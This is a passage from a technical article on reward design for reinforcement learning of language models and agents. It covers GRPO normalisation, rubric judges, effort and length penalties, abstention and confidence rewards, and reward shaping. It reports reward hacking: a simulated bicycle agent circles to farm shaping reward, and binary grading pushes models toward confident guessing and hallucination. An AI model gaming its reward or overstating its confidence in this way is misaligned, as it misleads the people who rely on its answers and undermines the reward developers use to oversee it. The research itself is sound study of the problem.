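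GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can make small score differences larger relative to the penalty but not relative to the noise. A group with two answers at 0.51 and six at 0.50 produces the same advantages as one with two right answers and six wrong ones. When the standard deviation is small, the division weakens a separate penalty term by comparison, in effect multiplying its coefficient b by the standard deviation.

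The division also enlarges the noise by the same factor. In the same group, the gap of 0.01 is 2.3 standard deviations if the grader is perfect. If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, they make up nearly all of the spread, and the gap shrinks to a tenth of a standard deviation. When all eight answers are equally good, their scores differ only by noise, and GRPO still scales that noise into full-size advantages. Without the division, very slight noise would cause only a very small update.

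### Judges with coarse scales

Developers often use a second language model, the judge, to grade answers to open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the scoring tools in the company's evaluation and fine-tuning services, says that partial credit is sometimes more helpful than a score of 0 or 1. It advises developers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp" because, it says, gradual changes in the score help the optimiser identify which changes to an answer matter. The guide offers no experiment to support this, and OpenAI is now withdrawing graders and the services they belong to.

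The guide's own sample judge scores less smoothly than this advice recommends. It gives 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for a somewhat similar meaning and 0 for anything else, so a group of similar answers will often tie. OpenAI also recommends checking that the grader ranks answers in the same order as human experts do. This tests the grader's accuracy but not how far apart its scores are, so a grader that scored three answers at 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 would pass if their order were right.

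Judges that use whole numbers from 1 to 10 have the same problem if most answers deserve a 7. One remedy is to average the possible grades, weighted by the judge's token probabilities, instead of taking the single grade it prints. Suppose the judge gives the first answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the second answer 90% and 10%. The most probable grade is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.1. This breaks the tie, although the difference is only about 0.03 after rescaling to 0–1. Whether such a small difference reflects quality or noise depends on the judge.

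Another remedy is to compare answers in pairs. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring each answer separately limits how well a judge can tell answers apart, and proposes pairwise comparison with criteria adapted to the two answers. In a simple version of pairwise scoring, each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge ranks eight answers consistently, the rewards run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, even when the answers are almost identical in quality. GRPO's division has the same drawback. Comparing every pair also takes 28 judgements instead of eight.

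### What rubrics add

A rubric breaks the judgement up into separate criteria. In the usual form, the judge answers yes or no to each one, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric, averaging 7.5 criteria, for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, an answer is graded on whether it applies the right formula for the dose of bicarbonate, recommends a safe amount for the first four hours and explains why a full correction would be risky.

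The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in groups of 16 answers. For comparison, they trained the same model with a judge that graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved a relative improvement over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physicians' grading criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

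A finer scale can't explain these gains. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single grade from 1 to 10, the same scale as in the comparison run. Adding up the yes-or-no answers with fixed weights allows more varied scores but gave weaker results overall. A further experiment suggests that the judge mainly benefited from better information:

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
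|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

About two thirds of the total improvement came with the reference answer alone. Gunjal and colleagues also found that with rubrics, judges of every size more often preferred an answer that practitioners had approved to an altered version of it, and that small judges improved the most. This evidence suggests that rubrics help mainly by making the grades more accurate.

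Weighting criteria by importance can separate answers that meet the same number of criteria but different ones, but it made little difference. The score was 37.2% with the full rubric and 38.8% without the labels that marked some criteria as more important. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

### When answers outgrow the rubric

A rubric that separates answers well at the start can stop doing so as the policy improves. If a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria and an answer meets each one independently with probability q, the standard deviation of the score is 0.18 when q is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.9 and 0.035 when it is 0.99. At 0.99, more than half of groups of eight answers consist entirely of perfect scores. Changing the weights doesn't separate these answers, because an answer that meets every criterion gets full marks under any weighting.

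The spread is widest when q is 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write rubrics, they suggested that a model should fail about half of the criteria, perhaps without intending to match this value.

SEVA shows that parts of a reward can stop separating attempts at different times. After a binary reward produced no progress, Yuan and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum of five scores, for format, use of evidence, reasoning, verdict and diagnosis of errors, plus a small adjustment for confidence. The share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 72% to 100%, and the average score for use of evidence rose from 0.917 to 0.997. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.997 means the standard deviation can be at most 0.055, so this score could no longer separate many attempts. The paper reports that the model learned such habits within the first 150 steps and improved its verdicts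 over the other 200. Its F1 score, a measure of the verdicts' accuracy, rose from 64.9 to 69.0.

When little can still be gained on any part of the reward, further progress requires telling excellent answers from good ones. *Chasing the Tail* argues that errors in the reward do the most damage here, because the ideal final policy weights answers exponentially by score. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 1 by about 150 times as much as that of an answer that scores 0.5. The final policy therefore produces almost only top-scoring answers, and mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly affect it.

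The same formula shows that a tie at the top is less harmful than a wrong order. Suppose the reward gives the same top score to the best tenth of the starting policy's answers. As the penalty weight goes to zero, the policy gives only answers from that tenth, in their original proportions, so its average answer is at the 95th percentile of the starting policy's answers. If the reward instead ranks the best tenth in reverse order, still above all other answers, the policy converges to the worst of them, at the 90th percentile.

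To make rubrics more discriminating, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from stronger models and scored them with the current rubric. They then asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished the top two answers, added the difference to the rubric and repeated the process. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied until a new criterion asked whether the answer called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers used the rubrics to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO. The table gives the share of comparisons in which its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, the developer's own fully trained version:

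| Rubric | General questions | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer runs, models trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while the best refined rubrics delayed the decline considerably. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. This was done deliberately to avoid a mismatch between two graders, but it makes the win rates less independent. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the gain was smaller, from 0.300 to 0.351.

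Even the refined rubrics worked poorly on strong answers. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the most varied refinement raised this to 47.9%. These figures count ties as errors. If the original rubrics did no worse than chance on the pairs where they gave the two answers different scores, at least 19% of the pairs must have tied. On pairs from the weaker base model, the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 66.2% of the time before refinement and 69.8% after.

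Zhang and colleagues finished refining their rubrics before training began. A developer could also update them during training, using pairs of the policy's latest answers, so that new criteria replace those that every answer already meets. Scores under different versions of a rubric would not be comparable, but GRPO only compares answers within a group, so grading each group with a single version would be enough.

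### Adding a rubric to a test result

Rubrics are also useful for tasks with an objective check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which a binary reward would accept. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, did something similar for agents that repair software. The usual reward for these agents depends only on whether the program passes all its tests, so a direct repair gets the same reward as a long and wasteful one.

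*SWE-TRACE* adds a score s between 0 and 1 from a model that grades the finished attempt against a rubric for the particular bug. The criteria include whether the agent looked in the right files, made the right kind of change, avoided pointless repetition and kept to a reasonable number of steps. The paper calls this feedback dense, but the reward is a single graded score at the end:

failed attempt: (1 − γ) × s
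successful attempt: γ + (1 − γ) × s

The constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.6, failed attempts earn between 0 and 0.4 and successful ones between 0.6 and 1, so a good rubric score can never lift a failure above a success. The researchers compared this reward with the test result alone, starting both runs from the same supervised model. The scores are the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

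| Model size | Tests only | Tests and rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 36.2% | 38.9% | +2.7 points |
| 30 billion parameters | 61.1% | 63.5% | +2.4 points |

The gains are modest, at about a dozen extra issues solved per model, but both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. That may be a direct result of the criteria that reward economy. The supervised models appear to be the ones that scored 37.8% and 59.2% earlier in the paper. If so, training on tests alone made the smaller model slightly worse, and training with the rubric left it only 1.1 points above its starting level. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ranking failures and how much from ranking successes.

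Han and colleagues used GRPO, which scales rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, so the size of a rubric gap matters less than its reliability. If all eight attempts in a group fail, seven with a rubric score of 0.50 and one with 0.52, that 0.02 difference affects the policy as much as a single real success would, even if it is only noise.

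## How a flat reward makes an agent drop a behaviour that was improving

Developers often add small terms to the main reward, such as a penalty for energy use or long answers. These terms hardly affect the ranking in a group of attempts that contains both successes and failures. But if every attempt fails, a binary main reward is flat, meaning it gives them all the same score, and the small terms alone determine which attempts become more likely. If progress takes effort and the small terms penalise effort, training then favours the attempts that made the least progress.

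### What a small cost does

In the earlier example, the policy gets stuck with probability 0.89, gets halfway with probability 0.10 and solves the task with probability 0.01. Suppose the reward stays binary, but every attempt that finishes the first stage now incurs an effort penalty of 0.02. The total reward is then 0.98 for a solved attempt, −0.02 for a halfway attempt and 0 for a stuck attempt.

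In a group of eight where seven attempts get stuck and one gets halfway, the mean reward is −0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.0066. GRPO therefore gives the halfway attempt an advantage of −2.65 and each stuck attempt +0.38, so the update makes getting halfway less likely and getting stuck more likely. Without the penalty, all eight rewards would be equal and would have no effect on the update.

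The small penalty produces a large negative advantage because GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the rewards. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a right answer under a two-valued reward as the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. For one right answer in eight, this is √7, or about 2.65. If one attempt in eight gets halfway and is penalised by 0.02, its advantage is therefore −2.65, as large as the +2.65 that a lone solved attempt receives.

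Paying for progress helps only if the payment is larger than the cost:

| Payment for getting halfway | Reward after the cost | Advantage of the halfway attempt | Advantage of each stuck attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | +0.01 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

A reward of 0.01 for the improvement makes no difference in this group, but a reward of 0.03 reverses the update. The reward for an improvement must exceed the reward the agent loses by making it, and by enough to stand out from any noise in the grader.

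Counting ties would not reveal the problem, because in groups of eight the penalty cuts the share of ties from 92% to 39%, exactly as half a point for getting halfway did. The difference is that the 53% of groups with stuck and halfway attempts but no solution now push the policy towards getting stuck.

Under this reward, finishing the first stage is still better on average than giving up. One in eleven attempts that finish it goes on to solve the task, so finishing it earns an average of 1/11 − 0.02, or about 0.07, while getting stuck earns nothing. If the learner only subtracts the group mean, its average update favours finishing the first stage. The advantages of the attempts that finish it add up to +0.05 per group on average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes that average to −1.4, so the policy learns to finish the first stage less often.

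The division changes how much each group counts. Without it, a lone success has an advantage of +0.86 and a lone halfway attempt −0.0175, so one success outweighs dozens of penalties for effort. With it, the advantages are +2.65 and −2.65, and groups with halfway attempts but no success are about seven times as common as groups with a success. Larger groups help only partly, since 53% of groups of 64 still contain no success.

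Full solutions become rarer along with halfway attempts, because a solution also requires the first stage. If the policy finishes that stage in 1.1% of attempts instead of 11%, and the second stage stays as hard as before, the success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

### Standing still in a valley

The continuous mountain-car task, a standard test for control algorithms, penalises effort in this way. In a widely used software version, documented in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a car starts at the bottom of a valley and must reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to push it straight up. Full force changes the velocity by 0.0015 per step, while the slope can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed.

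At each step, the agent chooses a force a between −1 and 1 and loses 0.1 × a² points. Reaching the top earns 100 points and ends the attempt, which otherwise ends after 999 steps. An agent that never reaches the top scores −99.9 if it uses full force throughout, about −33 if it chooses forces uniformly at random, and 0 if it does nothing, which is the best possible score for a failed attempt. Any successful attempt scores above 0, because even 999 steps at full force deduct less than 100 points.

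Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, trained PPO on this task and reported that it "quickly learns the locally optimal policy of doing nothing". Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states solved the task in only some of the five runs. Their own algorithm, which trains a collection of policies to spread out over the possible states, consistently found a good solution.

*GEP-PG* (2018) measured how many steps agents took to first reach the top, with 1,000 trials per method. One method was DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which trains one network to predict future reward and another to choose actions with high predictions. With random noise added to its actions, DDPG reached the top within 50,000 steps in only 22% of trials. With noise added to the network's parameters instead, it did so in 42%. A search that ignored the reward and tried to produce varied behaviour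 took about 3,800 steps on average and never as many as 50,000. It usually succeeded in its opening phase, when its policies were still essentially random.

*GEP-PG* attributes the difference to the energy charge, which can steer DDPG in the wrong direction until it finds the goal. But the agents also explore differently. The varied search keeps one policy for a whole attempt, and by luck that policy may keep pushing the car in the direction it is already moving, which is nearly the solution. DDPG's results differed between the two kinds of noise even though the reward was the same, which suggests that exploration matters. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) also shows that algorithms like DDPG can settle on a poor solution when rewards are sparse, even in a very simple control problem. The energy charge is therefore probably only part of the explanation for DDPG's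 failures.

Agarwal and colleagues built a harsher task that penalises only progress. The agent enters one of two combination locks, each a chain of H steps. At each step, one of the ten actions leads onwards and incurs a penalty of 1/H, while the other nine lead to a dead end without penalty. Opening a lock is always worthwhile, because the penalties total 1 and the reward is 5 or 2, depending on the lock. PPO succeeded in all 20 runs when the locks had two steps, but in none when they had 5, 10 or 15. The penalty may not be the only cause here either, because an agent choosing at random gets through a five-step lock only once in 100,000 attempts.

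### When length or format decides

Developers often train language models with a penalty for length, because long reasoning uses a lot of compute. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses a GRPO group of two wrong answers. The shorter answer gets a slightly higher reward, so its advantage is +1 and the longer answer's is −1. These advantages are the same whether the answers have 900 and 901 tokens or 900 and 9,000. The policy learns to produce shorter wrong answers, which may hurt its performance on hard problems that it could solve only with longer reasoning.

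According to the paper's proof, the advantages also grow without limit as the lengths converge. That can't happen in a group of two, because the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean are both half of the gap between the rewards, so their ratio is always 1. The proposed remedy of applying the length penalty only to correct answers is still sound, because two wrong answers then get the same reward, which is better than ranking them by length.

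A format reward can determine the update in the same way. If all eight answers are wrong but six earn 0.1 for correct formatting, those six get advantages of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73. This can be useful early in training, since an automatic grader can't credit an answer it can't find. Yuan and colleagues' claim-checking model learned to format its output before its verdicts improved. But the update also reinforces the rest of each well-formatted answer, including its faulty reasoning.

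The correctness reward is also nearly flat when almost every answer is right. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a group with 15 correct answers out of 16, in which a length penalty can give correct but longer-than-average answers negative advantages. Before the penalty, a correct answer's reward is only 1/16, or 0.0625, above the group's average. If its penalty exceeds the average penalty by more than 0.0625, its advantage becomes negative. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, the penalty difference would have to exceed 0.75.

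A large enough penalty can make a correct answer's advantage negative even when correctness varies a lot. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), a length penalty moves a correct answer's advantage from +1 to −0.17. The initial advantage of +1 implies that half of the answers are right. Wrong answers earn zero and every correct answer still earns more than that, but the penalised answer's reward falls below the group's average.

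*MO-GRPO* (2025) explains these cases with a general rule. When a developer adds up several rewards, the one with the highest variance has the most influence on GRPO's advantages. Suppose one answer in eight is correct, so correctness has a standard deviation of 0.33, and a length penalty has a standard deviation of 0.02. The penalty then has about 6% as much influence as correctness. If no answer is correct, the penalty has all the influence because the correctness reward is the same for every answer.

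*MO-GRPO* rescales each reward by its spread, and reports that this consistently avoided reward hacking in tests on translation, instruction following and simple choice problems. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. This improved both formatting and correctness in a tool-use task.

Normalising correctness and length separately helps when correctness varies a little, but not when it doesn't vary. In an all-wrong group, every normalised correctness score is zero, while the normalised length scores keep their full size. Separate normalisation can also give length more influence in mixed groups. In the group with one correct answer, length goes from having about 6% as much influence as correctness to having just as much, unless the developer gives length a lower weight.

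### Penalised near misses

Even without a side reward, a binary reward can work against progress. When a group contains at least one right answer, GRPO penalises all the wrong ones equally, whether they fail at the first step or the last. A near miss shares most of its steps with a right answer, so penalising the near miss can also make those steps, and therefore the right answer, less likely.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested how penalising wrong answers affects the probability of right ones, using small Qwen and DeepSeek models on maths problems. They sampled eight answers per question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, performed one GRPO update and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed. For many questions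 it hardly rose, and for a significant share of the DeepSeek model's questions it fell. When they repeated the update without penalising wrong answers, it usually rose much more, often several times as much.

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that had the right result in the wrong format. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer lists all ten primes correctly and rightly leaves out 2, but also omits 29, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list as much as the mistake that follows it.

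Deng and colleagues trace the effect to the way a network represents text. The network turns everything written so far into a vector and uses it to predict the next token. If a wrong answer and a right answer have similar vectors at some point, lowering a token's probability in one tends to lower it in the other. Their theorem, which assumes that training can adjust these vectors freely, gives a score for how strongly a group's wrong answers hold back its right ones. For one model, the ten questions with the highest scores included six of the ten with the smallest gains. For another, they included five. A random choice of ten questions would have included about two.

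Removing the penalties altogether is not the answer. It lowered a Qwen maths model's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1% with ordinary GRPO to 39.8%. That fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties alone can improve a model's maths. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty only on those tokens in wrong answers that would do the most harm to the right ones:

| Model and training data | GRPO | With selective penalties |
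|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9% | 36.3% |

All five averages rose, but two of the five benchmarks are small. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points and AIME24 scores in steps of 3.3, which implies 40 and 30 questions. The largest model's improvement came almost entirely from five more AMC questions and one more AIME question. On the other three benchmarks, its average fell from 42.6% to 41.3%. The direct measurements of probability are therefore stronger evidence than the benchmark scores.

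*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theorem to agents that use tools such as search engines. It again finds that wrong answers do more harm when they resemble right ones. It adds that unlikely wrong answers have a disproportionately large effect, because penalising an improbable token produces a larger gradient.

A graded reward would distinguish near misses from hopeless answers from the start. Suppose a group has one right answer, three near misses and four hopeless answers. Under the binary reward, all seven wrong answers get an advantage of −0.38. If near misses earn a reward of 0.5, their advantage rises to +0.54 and that of the hopeless answers falls to −0.90. The steps that near misses share with the right answer then become more likely, but so does the mistake that follows them.

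### Admitting doubt

Binary grading also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. A guess that is right with probability p earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models still produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, after training. They asked a DeepSeek model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

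Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some response always earns 1, so the model must give at least one response a positive chance of being right. That response's expected score is higher than the certain 0 for abstaining.

Suppose a policy abstains half the time and otherwise guesses with a 30% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.15. A right guess has an advantage of +0.85, while a wrong guess and an abstention both have −0.15, so the update discourages them equally. Because guesses have an average advantage of +0.15, they replace the abstentions over time.

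Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Even if a model has access to a search engine, binary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

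Their remedy is to charge for mistakes. The instructions state a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average reward for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t:

| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Average reward if p = 0.3 | Average reward if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
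| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The paper gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because a hidden one would force every developer to guess how cautious a model should be. They acknowledge that a scheme with three outcomes is still crude. It treats all errors as equally serious and ignores other ways to express doubt, such as hedging or asking a question.

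Kalai and colleagues designed these penalties for wrong answers for use in evaluation. As a training reward, they could recreate the mountain-car problem, with "I don't know" as the equivalent of standing still. At a threshold of 0.5, a model that currently gets 30% of some type of question right does better by abstaining, even if practice would have raised its success rate to 80%. Once it always abstains, every answer in a group gets the same reward, and the model no longer practises. Varying the stated threshold during training could prevent this, because the model would still do better by attempting questions with a threshold of zero.

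### Scoring the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the model answer every question but require it to state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge predicted probabilities. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as:

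average reward = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model does best by stating the true probability p that the answer is right, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.3, stating a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 1 earns −0.4. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so giving the likeliest answer with its true probability always does at least as well.

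Other scoring rules can break this guarantee. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no limit. If it replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberate falsehood given with zero confidence earns 0. Answering honestly earns more than lying only when the answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right.

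Damani and colleagues compared their reward with a binary one by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then also tested it on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence:

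| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, then a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After binary training, the model was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same error rate that claimed certainty on every question would have the same scores. Adding the confidence term removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

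The reward accounts for most of this improvement. Asking the binary-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only to 0.34. The model trained on confidence had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

On maths problems, the combined reward lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7% versus 72.9%. But a separate confidence model, trained to predict which of the binary-trained model's answers were right, also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can therefore keep the binary reward and estimate confidence afterwards, but this requires training and running a second large model. On unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the combined reward was better calibrated than the separate models, although its error of 0.21 to 0.25 was still high. Damani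 and colleagues note that their model sometimes expresses high confidence in several contradictory answers.

The HotpotQA figures depend on exact matching with reference answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a valid answer can fail to match because the reference list omits it. A model trained this way learns to predict whether its answer will match the list, which is not quite the same as predicting whether the answer is right.

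The combined reward is also flat when the model states zero confidence. At the same stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so the difference is 1 at q = 0.5, 0.2 at q = 0.1 and zero at q = 0. If a model learned early in training to claim zero confidence on the hardest questions, its right and wrong answers to those questions would earn the same reward. This does not seem to have happened on HotpotQA, where correctness and calibration improved together, but the untrained model already got 40% of the HotpotQA questions right.

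In a group where every answer is wrong, each answer gets a reward of −q², where q is its stated confidence, so the ranking depends only on confidence. The designers want this for the confidence statement, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, including the reasoning. If seven poor answers state a confidence of 0.1 and one near miss states 0.8, the near miss gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

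## Rewards for distance covered and progress made

Animal trainers dealt with flat rewards long before engineers did. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted pigeons to peck a particular spot in a box. A trainer who gives food only for a peck on the spot may wait hours, days or weeks for the first one. Skinner instead gave food as soon as the bird turned slightly towards the spot. Once the bird turned often, he withheld food until it moved a little towards the spot. He then rewarded only positions closer and closer to the spot, then a slight forward movement of the head, and finally only when the bird touched the spot with its beak. A hungry bird that was used to the box usually learned to peck the spot in two or three minutes.

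Skinner called this method shaping, or the reinforcement of successive approximations. The reward is still binary, because the bird either gets food or doesn't. The trainer moves the criterion so that some of the bird's current movements meet it and others don't. Once the bird has learned to approach the spot, it no longer gets food for just turning towards it.

### How fast to raise the criterion

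If the trainer raises the criterion beyond anything the animal currently does, every attempt again earns the same reward. A policy trained with GRPO would then stop improving, unless small penalties made it worse. An animal usually gets worse even without penalties, because behaviour that no longer brings food fades, which psychologists call extinction. It can lose the approximations it had already learned.

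How far a trainer can raise the requirement for a reward in one step depends on how much the behaviour varies. Suppose the height of a pigeon's head follows a normal distribution and the trainer rewards only heights above some line. If the line is one standard deviation above the average, about one in six movements earns food. At two standard deviations, one in 44 does, and at four, only about one in 32,000, which makes food about 700 times as rare as at two.

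Small, slow steps can waste time when the target is within the range an animal already covers. Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980), in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, rewarded pecks at particular places in an area ten inches wide and moved the rewarded place back and forth. They tried steps of 0.5 to 3 inches, and between 25 and 400 rewards before each move. Larger steps produced larger shifts in pecking, and moving the place after few rewards worked about as well as moving it after many. They concluded that rapid and relatively large steps are the most efficient. The birds only had to change where they pecked, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour that an animal has never shown.

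Psychologists later replaced the trainer's judgement with a rule called the percentile schedule, which sets the criterion from the animal's own recent behaviour. In one experiment the target was a run of 12 responses. A run earned a reward if it came closer to 12 than 67% of the runs from the last 24 trials that lay on the same side of the target. The chance of a reward therefore stayed at about one in three however well the animals did, and their average run rose to about 10. A binary reward with a success rate of one third would leave only 4% of GRPO groups of eight tied. But the percentile rule needs a measure of closeness to the target, which a check for success doesn't provide.

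### The bicycle that rode in circles

Engineers usually reward approximations of the desired behaviour with a bonus that stays in place throughout training. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. The agent had to learn both skills together, and a reward only for arriving would have stayed constant for a very long time. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and they noted that the reward function encouraged this.

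Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns one point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing when it gets further away. A direct ride earns 1,000 points and then ends. Riding in a circle with a radius of 50 metres brings the agent about 100 metres closer during half of each lap, so ten laps earn about as much as reaching the goal. The agent earns points more slowly by circling, but it can keep earning them indefinitely.

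Robot football has the same weakness if the designer rewards a robot for touching the ball, because the robot can collect that reward repeatedly without scoring a goal.

### Paying for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules out such loops. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a score to every situation. For a bicycle it could be minus the distance to the goal. Each move from a situation s to a situation s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

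F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ is 1, F is the change in the score, so a move away from the goal subtracts as much reward as the reverse move adds.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the idea with a short path through four places, here labelled A, B, C and D, to a goal after D. Every move between neighbouring places loses 1 point, the last move to the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. A simple bonus adds 3 points for each forward move before the last. For the potential-based version, let Φ be −9 at A, −6 at B, −3 at C and 0 at D and at the goal. Klassen's values of Φ run from 0 to 9, but only the differences matter here. Each forward move between neighbouring places again earns 3 extra points, but each backward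 move now loses an extra 3.

| Route | Original reward | With the simple bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour from B back to A | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, each detour adds a point, so the agent does best by going back and forth for as long as it can. With the potential, each of the three routes receives 9 extra points in total, so each detour still loses the agent 2 points, as it did originally.

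The total is the same because the sum telescopes, meaning that each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an attempt that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends after T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(s₀)

The terms between the start and the end cancel. If Φ(end) is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent's actions cannot change. With γ at 0.9, a detour from A to B and back adds 1.71 points but delays the rest of the journey by two steps. This delay cuts the value of the remaining extra reward from 9 points to 7.29, so the total is still 9.

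The same calculation works from any point in an attempt. Shaping lowers the expected future reward of every action in a situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. This holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

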